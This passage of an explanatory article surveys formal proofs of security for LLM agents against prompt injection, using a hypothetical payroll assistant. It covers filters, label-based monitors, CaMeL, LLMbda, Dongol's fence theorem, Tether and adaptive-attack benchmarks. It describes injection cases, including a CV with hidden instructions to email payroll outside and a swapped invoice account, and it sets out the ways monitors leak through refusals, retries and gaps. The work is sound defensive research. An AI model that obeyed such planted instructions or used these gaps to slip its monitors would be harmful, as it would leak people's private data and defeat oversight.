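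Jin wrote the same machine at four levels of detail, from a loose description to numbered steps. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1.00 at the three more detailed levels. ChatGPT-5 scored 0.90 at the third level but only 0.39 at the fourth, the most explicit. Phi4, a much smaller model, varied widely from run to run. Jin concludes that each model has its own range of detail in which it works best. The experiment used one simple task and models from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The machine was the same at every level, so a proof about it would have been equally valid whether ChatGPT-5 scored 0.90 or 0.39.

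A formal rule does have an advantage over an English one, because an ordinary program can evaluate it. If the payroll system computes allow₁ from the login before it releases a record, contractors can't get a record from it, whatever the model does. The company would then be relying on the last of the four claims, that the whole system enforces the instructions. To prove that claim, it would have to formally verify the software around the model.

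## The view that the proof should cover the system around the model

Researchers who hold this view assume that the model may do anything, including obey every instruction an attacker writes. They prove only that the code around it limits the harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model with a program running on an operating system. The operating system has to protect its files even if the program is hostile, so its security can't depend on how the program behaves. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for the parts that security does depend on. They try to keep it small, because a fault anywhere in it can break the guarantee.

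For the staff assistant, the trusted computing base would include the login, the payroll database and the code that connects them to the model. That is still a lot of software, but engineers know how to specify it and have verified parts of similar systems. The company also wouldn't need a new proof each time it replaced the model.

### Withholding the record

The simplest proof uses only the salary equation. For a contractor's request u and any two values r and r′ of Ana's record, the equation requires every answer to have the same probability. Suppose the application stops passing the record straight to the model. It first applies a filter f, which takes the user's role from the login and returns only what that user may see. A contractor may see no salaries, so the filter returns an empty text whatever the record contains:

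f(58,000) = f(72,000) = (empty)

The model therefore receives exactly the same tokens in both cases. Its probabilities depend only on those tokens and its own fixed parameters, so

P(answer | prompt, u, f(r)) = P(answer | prompt, u, f(r′))

and the assistant as a whole satisfies the salary equation. The proof covers every message a contractor could type, because u can be any text as long as it is the same on both sides. Role-play, other languages and strings of near-nonsense make no difference. The equality is also exact, so a contractor who asks two thousand questions still learns nothing about Ana's pay.

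The same argument works for employees. The filter gives Ben only his own salary, so if Ana's salary changes and Ben's doesn't, the model receives the same text as before.

The proof holds only if nothing else in the context depends on the salary. The company can break this condition in several ways without noticing. The assistant might keep notes from an HR manager's conversation and load them into a contractor's. A budget report might list the same figures under another name. A search tool might pick the ten most relevant documents and then remove the forbidden ones, so a contractor who receives nine can infer that a tenth exists. Filtering before the search avoids this. If the company trained the model on payroll records, the model's parameters also depend on the salary, and filtering the context can't remove that dependence.

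This proves the last of the four claims, that the whole system enforces the rule. It proves nothing about the wording of the prompt. The proof would still hold if the company deleted the salary rule from the system prompt or replaced it with "Tell everyone what Ana earns". The model might then invent a figure, but the figure wouldn't depend on her record. The proof also doesn't show that the filter contains the right policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about enforcement in general. Checking the policy takes queries like the ones that found Dan's and Eva's requests.

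Filtering is much less helpful when the user has clearance. An HR manager is allowed to see every salary, so the filter lets the payroll through. If the manager asks how a candidate's expected pay compares with the team's, the model has to read both the payroll and the CV, and the CV may contain hidden instructions to email the payroll to an outsider. The application then has to control what the assistant does with data it has already read.

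### Monitors and labels

A runtime monitor limits what the assistant can do with data it has read, provided that every tool request goes through the monitor. Security engineers call this condition complete mediation. A simple monitor applies fixed rules, such as "no emails to outside addresses". Others keep a record of what the assistant has done, so they can allow outside emails until it reads the payroll and block them afterwards.

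Information-flow control is more precise because it labels each piece of data. One label might mark the data as secret or public, and another might mark its source as trusted or untrusted. Anything computed from several inputs takes the strictest label of each kind. For example, if the payroll is secret and trusted, and a CV is public and untrusted, a text based on both is secret and untrusted.

With ordinary code, the system can often trace which inputs affected which outputs. A language model mixes everything in its context, so the system has to treat every word of an answer as if it may depend on the whole context. The answer then gets the context's combined label.

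The monitor can check these labels before each call. It might block an email that would send secret data to an outside address, or a payment if the recipient's account number comes from an untrusted document. The second check would catch the invoice with the attacker's bank details, even though it contains no instruction for a filter to detect.

After the assistant has read one CV, everything it writes is also labelled untrusted, including its choice of the next tool, so a strict monitor would block most useful actions for the rest of the conversation. Dividing the work between two models prevents some of these blocks.

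### A planner that never reads the CV

The software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, an approach he called the dual-LLM pattern. As Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe it in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, a privileged model plans the task and issues the tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools and can only return values.

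Suppose an HR manager writes, "Read today's CV and email Ben the candidate's name and experience." The planner receives only this request and writes a short program:

```
cv = read_attachment("today's CV")
summary = quarantined("Give the name and years of experience", cv)
send_email("Ben", summary)
```

The CV contains hidden instructions to email the payroll to an outside address. When the interpreter, the trusted code that runs the program, reaches the first line, it stores the CV under the name "cv" and labels it untrusted. The planner has already finished and doesn't receive the text.

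On the second line, the quarantined model reads the CV, including the hidden text. Even if it follows the hidden instructions, it can't send an email. It can only return something other than the summary, such as "HR urgently needs the payroll at this address." The interpreter labels whatever it returns as untrusted.

Before the last line runs, the monitor checks the labels. Ben's name comes from the HR manager's request, so the recipient is trusted. The body is untrusted, but the company allows untrusted text in internal emails, and the body isn't secret because the program has read nothing secret. So the monitor allows the email.

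The attacker has controlled what Ben reads but not which tools run or who receives the message, because the program was complete before anyone opened the CV. Ben may still believe the message and send the payroll himself, and no proof about the assistant covers that.

The split alone doesn't protect secrets that the quarantined model has to read. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a program that reads a user's private notes and an outsider's email, asks the quarantined model for a reply based on both, and sends it to the outsider. An injection can make the model quote the notes in that reply. In a version with labels, the reply is marked private because the notes are, so the monitor blocks it. Dongol proves that this version is secure regardless of how the quarantined model behaves, but the monitor also blocks every legitimate reply.

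CaMeL and FIDES, two research systems from 2025, combine the dual-LLM pattern with labels. In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and co-authors, the planner writes a program like the one above, and an interpreter labels each value and checks a policy before each tool call. FIDES, by Manuel Costa and co-authors, labels messages and tool results, and can require that the decision to call a tool depend only on trusted data. It can also let through answers with only a few possible values, such as yes or no, because an attacker can do little with them.

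According to Garby and colleagues, FIDES has a noninterference theorem, but only for one fixed agent loop, and its confidentiality guarantee doesn't cover secrets that affect which step the agent takes next. They say CaMeL can run any program its planner writes but has no comparable theorem, and they found information flows that its labels miss.

### A small language with labels on everything

Garby and colleagues want a theorem that covers every program an agent might run, including programs that a model writes during the task. They designed LLMbda, a language whose rules enforce the labels. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built from functions. Theorists often use the lambda calculus because it has few constructions, so a proof about all programs has only a few cases.

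In their examples, a value can have the label U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither. Each rule for running a program also determines the label of the result. The conversation with the model has a label too. Once a program sends an untrusted CV to the model, the conversation and every later response are untrusted. Any code in a response runs with the conversation's label, so the theorem needs no assumption about what the model writes.

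Programs can also fork a conversation, which makes a temporary copy for one subtask and then discards it, or clear a conversation, which empties it. To query a CV safely, a program forks the conversation, clears the copy, sends it the CV and keeps only the answer. The answer is labelled U, but the main conversation keeps its old label because it never contains the CV. A programmer can write the dual-LLM pattern this way in a line or two, or choose a different arrangement, and the same theorem applies.

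The labels must also cover what a program reveals by which branch it takes. If a program emails "yes" only when Ana earns more than 60,000, the word itself isn't secret, but sending it reveals that her salary is above that amount. LLMbda therefore treats everything inside such a branch as depending on the secret.

Sometimes this means stopping a program that seems harmless. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a program tells the model that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model that x is true. Either way, it ends by asking for x. The interpreter stops the run at the second message. Labeling the conversation secret at that point wouldn't be enough, because if the secret is false, the program skips the second message, the conversation stays public, and the answer "false" reveals the secret.

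### Noninterference for programs that may not finish

The main theorem about LLMbda resembles the salary equation. Suppose two runs have the same public inputs but different secrets. Ideally, every publicly visible result would have the same probability in both. Garby and colleagues prove something slightly weaker because some runs loop forever and the interpreter stops others before they produce a result.

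Two sets of probabilities are called compatible if a third set is at least as large as both of them for every result and adds up to at most 100%. The table shows two cases, each with two possible answers.

| | "I can't share that" | "Please ask HR" | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana earns 58,000 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Ana earns 72,000, compatible | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Ana earns 72,000, incompatible | 90% | 10% | 0% |

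In the compatible case, the larger values for the two answers are 60% and 30%, which add up to 90%. The two salaries could therefore lead to the same underlying behaviour, with different runs cut short. In the incompatible case, the larger values are 90% and 30%, which add up to 120%. Unfinished runs can't explain such a difference, and the theorem rules it out.

If every run finishes, the probabilities in each set add up to 100%, so the two sets are compatible only if they are identical, and the result is again the salary equation. Otherwise, the total variation distance between the two sets of answers is at most the average probability of no result. In the compatible case, the distance is 10% and the limit is 20%.

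The proof defines a second way of running programs, which replaces a step with a dummy value as soon as the step's label rises above what the observer may see. This modified run gives the same probabilities for both salaries, because it never uses the salary. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the original run does, because it never gets stuck in a step it skips. Its probabilities are therefore the third set that the definition requires.

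The theorem allows a program to reveal something by failing to finish. A program that stops early if Ana earns 58,000 and finishes if she earns 72,000 satisfies the theorem, but a contractor who notices the difference learns which salary is real. Many guarantees about information flow permit this, and one such run reveals only one bit. The risk is greater if an attacker can run the program repeatedly, so the application also has to limit attempts.

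### Endorsement and the interpreter in Lean

Useful agents sometimes have to act on untrusted data. Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts incoming emails and puts the category in the subject line of its reply. The company's email tool accepts only trusted subjects, but the category is untrusted because it comes from a model that has read the email. The program therefore converts the category to one of four fixed words, then applies a command called "endorse", which changes its label to trusted. An attacker can still influence which word appears but can't write their own subject line.

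Endorsing a value removes only the label for untrusted data. By a further theorem, secrets stay protected whatever the attacker writes and whatever the program endorses. This separation is useful because a bad decision to trust a document can't expose the payroll to someone allowed to see only public data. The decision can still cause other harm, such as a payment to the wrong person.

In the tests, two of 1,296 runs under attack ended with the attacker's payment going through. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent's program had endorsed them. No theorem about labels can prevent this, because endorsement explicitly marks the contents as trusted. Disabling endorsement stopped the attack but also made legitimate requests of the same kind fail.

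Garby and colleagues wrote LLMbda's definitions, proofs and interpreter in Lean. The theorems are about the same interpreter that runs the agent and calls the model, whereas Cedar's users run a separate Rust version. Garby and colleagues believe LLMbda is the first program of this kind for running agents.

Another of their theorems connects this interpreter to the mathematical definition of the language. If all the model's possible replies are drawn in advance and the interpreter runs with that fixed list, each outcome has exactly the probability that the definition assigns to it. This assumes that the model's replies follow a fixed probability distribution for each conversation. The proof does not cover the network call to the model. It also does not cover real tools, because the language treats every data source as part of the program. Developers also have to label each source correctly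 and put a check in front of each sensitive tool.

### Security relative to an agent that never obeys

Noninterference is often too strict for an assistant that is supposed to share information. Suppose Alice wants her agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. The agent's replies to strangers then depend on her calendar, so the agent violates noninterference even though it does what she wants. Someone could specify exactly what the agent may release, but would have to do so for each task.

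Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan, which a trusted planner makes from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text, and both have the same monitor. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if

every pair of secrets that an attacker can tell apart through the agent is a pair that an attacker can tell apart through the reference agent

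The attacker may need to send the reference agent a different message to get the same information. Dongol adapted this definition from earlier work on processors, which execute some instructions before it is clear they are needed. Attacks such as Spectre exploit this early execution to read secrets. The earlier definition compares such a processor with one that always executes instructions in order.

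In an example called Meeting Reply, a stranger writes "send your calendar" instead of asking for a meeting, and the agent sends Alice's calendar. This doesn't violate relative security, because the stranger could have got the same calendar from the reference agent with a genuine request. In Reset Code, the agent also has access to a private account-reset code, and the injection asks it to include the code. No email makes the reference agent send the code, so this agent isn't relatively secure.

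In another example, Alice asks for a summary of an email, and the plan made from her request looks up her account number before reading the email. The email instructs the model to fetch a web address containing the number, which would reveal it to whoever runs the website. The reference agent reveals nothing because the plan never fetches anything, but the real agent leaks the number. Fenced Summariser prevents the leak with a fence, a rule by which the monitor withdraws the web-fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model can still attempt the call, but the monitor refuses it.

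### The fence theorem

Dongol proves that a fence works for every plan, provided that when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The proof compares the agent with the reference agent step by step. Whenever the model makes an injected call, the monitor refuses it and the attacker sees nothing, so the reference agent can wait. At every other step, both agents do the same thing. The attacker therefore sees the same messages from both.

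The conditions are stricter than those of the filtering proof. The attacker must not see refusals, for example in an error message. The attacker may see the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. Each injected instruction must be a single tool call. The model may obey at any moment and put any secret in the call, but the moments must follow a schedule fixed in advance, so the theorem does not cover a model whose timing depends on a secret. If the agent runs forever, the model must also eventually return to its plan.

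The theorem also needs a trusted plan that exists before the agent reads anything untrusted. An agent whose model chooses each step as it goes has no such plan, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. The theorem covers only leaks, so an injection that makes the agent delete a file or send money without revealing a secret doesn't violate relative security.

Some of Dongol's other examples show how easily a small change in the design alters the result:

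| Agent | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Reads an email, then a secret, then withdraws the sending tool | Leaks |
| Middle Fence | Withdraws the tool after the email but before the secret | Leaks data already in memory |
| Early Fence | Withdraws the tool before reading the email | Secure |
| Budget Race | Allows one message, and the injection sends it first | Leaks |
| Tool Approval | The user approves the sending of one message | Leaks |
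| Call Approval | The user approves the exact text of the message | Secure unless the attacker sees the timing |
| Poisoned Variable | An injected program overwrites a text that the plan later sends | Leaks unless the system discards the change |

The two approval designs show why a company can't rely on just any confirmation button. If Alice approves only the use of the email tool, an injected call can use up her approval before her own message goes out. If she approves the exact text, the injected call can only send the text she was already going to send.

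Relative security can also accept injections that leak too much. Suppose a plan lets anyone check one guess at a four-digit code, and an injection makes the agent send the whole code. The definition accepts this injection because, for any two codes, an attacker of the reference agent could tell them apart by guessing one of them. Yet a single guess made without knowing the code has only a one in 10,000 chance of being right. Dongol points out this problem with a similar example and defines a stricter version in which the message sent to the reference agent may not depend on the secret. The fence theorem also holds for this version.

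A monitor that refuses every tool call also satisfies relative security, because the reference agent has the same monitor and is equally useless. In the earlier example, blocking the email tool would stop the assistant from sending Ben the summary of the CV, but relative security doesn't measure that loss.

Dongol judged 25 small agents in this way. Ten were secure, nine leaked, and the result for the other six depended on assumptions such as what the attacker could see. Most of the positive results cover only the attack in the example, though a few, like the fence theorem, cover a whole class of attacks. The definitions and proofs take up about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a proof system similar to Lean. Claude Code helped write them, which need not weaken the proofs, because Isabelle checked every one. A person still had to confirm that the definitions match the paper, and Dongol reports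 doing so.

### Tether's verified policy engine

The agents in Dongol's examples have a handful of tools with fixed effects, but a coding agent can run any command on a computer, and the text of a command may not reveal which files it reads or where it sends them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs each of a coding agent's commands on a temporary copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. The monitor records the command's system calls (the requests programs make to the operating system) and translates them into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits all the actions, the monitor makes the file changes permanent and sends the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

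The policy can use labels that follow data from file to file. In the paper's main example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and then repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows only the first, because the copied data keeps its "sensitive" label. If a program reads one file and then writes to another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first. This causes some false alarms, but it catches transfers that the command doesn't show.

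Sistla and colleagues call this a verified policy engine, and their proofs support the name. They wrote the policy language in Lean and proved that adding an allow rule never overrides a deny rule, that rule order doesn't matter, and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One is that secret data never reaches an outside computer, no matter how many steps the agent takes or how it combines them. They used a language model to write proofs like these, and Lean checked them.

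These properties are weaker than noninterference. Sistla and colleagues say Tether can't precisely guarantee noninterference because it observes only one run at a time. For example, a program that uploads a harmless file only when Ana earns more than 60,000 could reveal something about her salary even though no secret data leaves the computer.

The proofs are also about sequences of actions such as "copy" and "upload", so they apply to real commands only if the tracing records every action correctly. Sistla and colleagues checked this by running randomly generated commands and comparing the recorded actions with the expected ones. They fixed the errors they found but didn't prove that none remain.

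## Whether a proof still holds in the running system

A theorem about an agent protects a company only if the software the company runs meets the theorem's assumptions. Defenders of proofs think engineers can make those assumptions true, while critics think attackers will target whatever the proof leaves out. For agents, the two sides can argue about specifics because some of the people who proved the theorems also listed their assumptions.

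### Seven conditions on the runtime

Dongol gives the most explicit list of conditions that a proof places on the running system. Under the fence theorem, a monitor prevents injected leaks by withdrawing risky tools before the agent reads anything untrusted. For the theorem to apply, the software that runs the agent must meet seven conditions. The last column shows how the staff assistant might break each one, with some examples taken from Dongol.

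| Condition | What it requires | How the staff assistant might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan, so the model can't skip or change steps | The model may drop steps that look unnecessary |
| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor | The assistant has a web browser that the monitor doesn't control |
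| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the read | The application adds new emails to the context automatically |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see | An error message shows the refused request |
| Limited observation | The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | A reply on the user's screen loads an image from the attacker's server |
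| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted text | Notes about a CV return the next day |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to sources that the plan trusts | The company calendar accepts invitations from outsiders |

Some of these conditions are easy to meet. AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for agents, checks and carries out every tool call itself, which Dongol considers enough for complete mediation and mediated reads. Other conditions conflict with features people want, such as the detailed error messages developers rely on and the memory of earlier conversations that many users like.

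A system that was proved secure can be insecure in practice if one condition of the proof fails. In one of Dongol's examples, a monitor blocks every email that contains private notes, and the agent is secure however its quarantined model behaves, as long as the attacker can't see refused requests. If the attacker can see them, hidden instructions can cause the notes to be put into an email, and the attacker learns them when the monitor refuses it.

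Adding a tool can also invalidate a result. Dongol's email summariser is secure if it can either read the inbox or fetch web pages, but it leaks if it can do both. A company that gives a new tool to an agent already proven secure therefore has to check again whether the theorem applies.

Even if all seven conditions hold, the fence theorem covers only leaks, and excludes those through the timing of the agent's messages. Dongol does judge the example agents against an attacker who can time their replies, but excludes other side channels and tools that an attacker has tampered with. Dongol also excludes a search engine that the attacker runs, because the agent's query may contain private data and the attacker can choose the results after reading it.

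A planner's mistake is harder to notice. Suppose an HR manager asks the assistant to send a salary summary to Ben, and the planner writes a plan that sends it to a mailing list that includes outsiders. The reference agent, which never obeys injections, runs the same plan and makes the same disclosure, so the disclosure does not violate relative security.

Dongol also leaves out multi-agent systems. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attack on such a system, in which the attacker plants an instruction in a database. In CaMeL, no planner should read untrusted data. But when agents pass messages to each other, an email agent's planner can receive the planted instruction directly and send private information to the attacker. This can happen even if each agent keeps its own planner apart from the data it retrieves, because an agent may wrongly trust a message from another agent.

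### Gaps in CaMeL and FIDES

Garby and colleagues found several faults in CaMeL's code, including one that involves branches a program doesn't take. Suppose a program changes a public variable only if Ana earns less than 60,000. CaMeL labels the variable secret if the program makes the change, but leaves it public if the program skips it. The unchanged value then reveals that Ana earns at least 60,000, and the monitor will let the program send it to an outsider. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s, and LLMbda stops a program before it can leak in this way.

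Another fault is in the ordinary Python code that reruns a program after it fails. This code is outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels, and it doesn't record that the failure may have depended on a secret. Whether the policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Most theorems about information flow allow one such bit per run, but with unlimited retries an attacker can collect many. An attacker can work out a salary between 20,000 and 200,000 from only 18 answers, because 2^18 is about 262,000. Garby and colleagues also found that text from an untrusted source became trusted when a program inserted it into longer text.

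The gaps in FIDES are deliberate. It doesn't track secrets that influence the agent's next step, and it has an option, which its designers left off in their own tests, to let through answers with only a few possible values. Garby and colleagues consider both choices defensible but hard to audit, because a reviewer can't tell from a single run whether a value got through as intended or because of a leak.

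These findings support the defenders more than the critics. CaMeL's designers have called formalisation an important next step, and a proof attempt would probably have exposed the skipped branch, because the proof would fail there. But the retry fault could still occur in a proven system. LLMbda's theorem does not rule out leaks from unfinished runs, so a company could reintroduce the fault by wrapping an LLMbda program in its own retry code. Garby and colleagues avoid this by putting the retries inside the language. Their agent tests its program on simulated tools until it works, and only then runs it on the real ones.

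### Two successful attacks on a proven agent

Garby and colleagues' own agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. They paired 16 of AgentDojo's banking tasks with nine attacks and ran each of the 144 pairs three times with each of three models. Both successful attacks were against GPT-5.2 and came from the same pair, in which the user asks the agent to pay whatever a file specifies.

Neither success contradicts a theorem. The guarantee that untrusted data can't reach the payment tool covers only programs that endorse nothing, and the agent's program had endorsed the altered file. The theorem that holds despite endorsement is about keeping secrets, and the payment revealed none. The model chooses what to endorse when it writes the program, before it has read any untrusted data, so an attacker can't influence the choice, but the model can still endorse too much.

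The figure of 1,296 also overstates how hard the test was. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool that the agent's program would never call for that task, so separating the planner from the data is usually enough to stop it. The other 47 pairs account for 423 runs, and the two successes are about 0.5% of these. For a model that resisted every attack on the 47 pairs, Garby and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for the resistance rate with a lower bound of 92.4%.

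They argue that the remaining failures show a limit of all information-flow defences, because four independent systems had the same ones. The failures overlap less than this suggests. CaMeL shares the payment case with LLMbda, and a different case with FIDES and a system called TACIT. In that second case, the agent quotes a hotel review and AgentDojo counts the quotation as a successful attack.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that such requests are a general weakness. It compared tasks by how much the user specifies, and attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever some document said. A monitor can't check whether an action matches the user's intention if the user has let the document decide what to do.

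### Attackers who study the monitor

When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve defences that had looked strong, most of the defences failed. Those defences relied on models or filters to recognise attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) tried a similar test on Progent, a monitor that checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. The check is deterministic, but a language model writes the rules and can widen them during a task.

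The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The experimenters took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, paired each task with every attack goal in its suite, and repeated the study three times. They compared a standard attack with one they adapted to target the model that updates Progent's rules. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Suite | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
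|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held against the adapted attack, which did slightly worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that making the attack look harmless to the model that writes the rules may also have made it less persuasive to the agent. The workspace tasks did not test Progent, because the small model ignored those attacks even without a defence. The team tried only one kind of adapted attack, and did not try attacks that use only actions the rules already permit. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this kind of defence, and describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

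Ma and colleagues ran a broader test with ten defences and five models. A language model rewrote each attack repeatedly, with no feedback except whether the previous version had succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, five defences had stopped nearly all the standard attacks. The rewritten attacks got past four of these defences, but not Progent. The failure rate of one of the four, a filter, rose from zero to 28%.

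*INFUSE* (2026) got less encouraging results when it adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that type commands into a shell. It tested five models on 200 combinations of attack and task for each defence, and neither defence clearly reduced the number of successful attacks. In nine of the ten comparisons, the confidence interval overlapped with that of the undefended agent. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, which left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. A shell is also unusually hard to restrict, since one command can do almost anything. Still, a company might make a similar adaptation if it borrows an idea from a proven design without the parts that the proof depends on.

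None of these experiments tested a system with a machine-checked theorem. They are evidence that rules outside the model are harder to defeat than filters, but they don't show how often a proof's assumptions fail.

### Bugs in verified software

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and co-authors examined three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or make it return wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and, most often, the unverified code that connected the proven part to the network and the disk. They found none in the verified protocols.

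CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C programs into machine code, has a similar history. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), its releases have had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. The bugs people found were in the specification or in parts without a proof, mostly in the last step, which writes out the finished instructions. The paper describes these as common engineering mistakes that systematic testing can catch.

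The total number of failures fell, which matters more to a company than where the remaining ones are. Critics could say that the failures moved to the unproven parts, as they predicted, but those parts are much smaller than the whole program, so engineers know where to look.

seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a proof that its code matches its specification. Its developers publish what the proof assumes. The hardware must work as documented, and the start-up code and some short passages in assembly language must be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must be switched off or trustworthy. The proofs also don't rule out that the system could leak information through timing.

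Software that runs on seL4 adds its own assumptions. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) describes a verified driver (a program that operates a piece of hardware) for a system built on seL4. The verification assumes that the proof checker, the processor, and an unverified tool that joins the driver to other code all work correctly. The driver also relies on some seL4 functions whose exact behaviour nobody has yet proved. According to the paper, no proof about a real product is ever "fully complete and self-contained".

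Engineers can remove some of these assumptions with more proofs. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, describes efforts to make proof checkers very small or to verify them too. *Igloo* (2020), which presents a method for verifying distributed systems, explains that engineers can avoid having to trust the operating system by connecting their proof to a verified one. Complete mediation, which is on Dongol's list, could also be proved by verifying the code that carries out tool calls. But no proof can remove the assumption about what an attacker can do, because that is a claim about the world. For example, whether an outsider can write to the company calendar depends on settings that an administrator may change.

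### Four theorems about signed prompts

Claims of "provable" security need careful reading, because a true theorem may cover much less than the claim. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, offer "provable security guarantees" for agents. In their system, every prompt carries a digital signature and a policy, which lists the resources it may use and those it may not. When an agent turns one prompt into another, for example by turning "analyse the sales data" into "search this report", the new policy is

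allowed = allowed by the old prompt ∩ allowed by the new request

denied = denied by the old prompt ∪ denied by the new request

The symbol ∩ keeps only what is on both lists, and ∪ keeps everything on either. From this, Rajagopalan and Rao prove that permissions never grow from one prompt to the next, and that once a prompt denies a resource, no later prompt can reach it. They also prove that a chain of prompts can't exceed a maximum length, because the system rejects longer ones.

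The theorems are correct and follow almost immediately from the definitions. They usefully guarantee that no sequence of tool calls can give an agent permissions that the original request lacked. But they are about lists of resources, and Rajagopalan and Rao also state that an attacker must break the cryptography to break the defence. That is true if the attacker has to forge a signature, but the agent itself signs each new prompt. If hidden text in a CV leads the agent to write a harmful prompt, the agent signs that too, and only the policy can stop it. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their system can't prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions, and they call policy writing its biggest limitation.

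In one of the paper's examples, the policy denies every file whose name matches "\*credential\*", and the paper reports that it blocks "cred.txt". Under the usual pattern-matching rules, that name doesn't match, because it doesn't contain "credential". The system might still refuse the file because it isn't on the allowed list. Either way, all four theorems hold, because none of them is about whether the patterns cover the right files.

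The test results need the same care. Rajagopalan and Rao report that they detected 100% of attacks in six categories, which they describe as exhaustive, with no false alarms. They don't say how many attacks they ran, and they put off the full details until publication. If they ran one attack per category, six detections out of six would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. The defence against reworded requests is a score from a language model. They call this layer advisory in one table but list its guarantee as cryptographic in another. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the system extends.

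### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree in much the same way about AI in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose that developers prove their systems safe. Such a proof needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

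Andrew Dickson objected later that year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs are about symbols and that any description of the physical world is only an approximation. For the threats that worry people most, such as an AI that helps someone create a dangerous virus, nobody can model human biology in enough detail or measure all the starting conditions. Even with a valid proof about one machine, the machine would need continual inspection because someone could alter its hardware.

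Defenders can reply that a world model needn't be exact. A proof based on it is still sound if the model includes everything that could happen, even if it also includes some things that couldn't. A verifier's bounds on a neural network can likewise be too wide and still be sound. This seems right, but someone has to show that the model leaves nothing out, which is roughly what Dickson thinks is impossible for biology.

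His objection is much weaker for the staff assistant. Proving that the assistant withholds Ana's record from contractors requires a correct description of a database and a login, and engineers can inspect both. The objection still has some force where people are involved, because no proof about the software can establish that the person using Ben's password is Ben, or that Ben won't act on a false message.

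### What would count as evidence

Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol for testing monitors like Progent and CaMeL. Attackers who know the policy optimise their text against it, and also try to forge labels, exploit side channels and trick users into approving actions. The testers run all 629 of AgentDojo's security cases and measure how often attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still completes and how often the system asks the user for approval. Nobody seems to have run this protocol in full, or on an agent with a machine-checked theorem.

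To settle the dispute, the testers would need to record which assumption each successful attack broke as well as the success rate, because the two sides disagree about where the failures come from. If most attacks exploited faults such as a missing label or a tool call that bypassed the monitor, engineers could fix these and extend the proof to cover them. The defenders would be right if later rounds then found fewer such faults. But if attacks kept succeeding through stolen logins, careless approvals and permissions that the policy granted, the critics would be right, because no further proof about the software would stop those attacks.

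It would also help to audit a few dozen companies' deployed agents against Dongol's seven conditions, then audit them again six months later, after the companies have added tools and changed settings.

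## How much useful work a provably restricted assistant can do

A company could make its staff assistant provably safe by blocking every tool call, so a guarantee means little without a count of the tasks the assistant can still complete. Supporters of proofs about the system around the model think the assistant can do most office work under the restrictions. Sceptics think the restrictions rule out the very tasks people want an agent for. Both sides take much of their evidence from AgentDojo, the test environment researchers have used for most of these systems.

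### How AgentDojo keeps score

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulated four settings: an office suite with email, calendar and files, the chat program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. They wrote 97 user tasks, such as paying the bill in a named file, and 27 attack goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Pairing each task with every attack in the same setting gives

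40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

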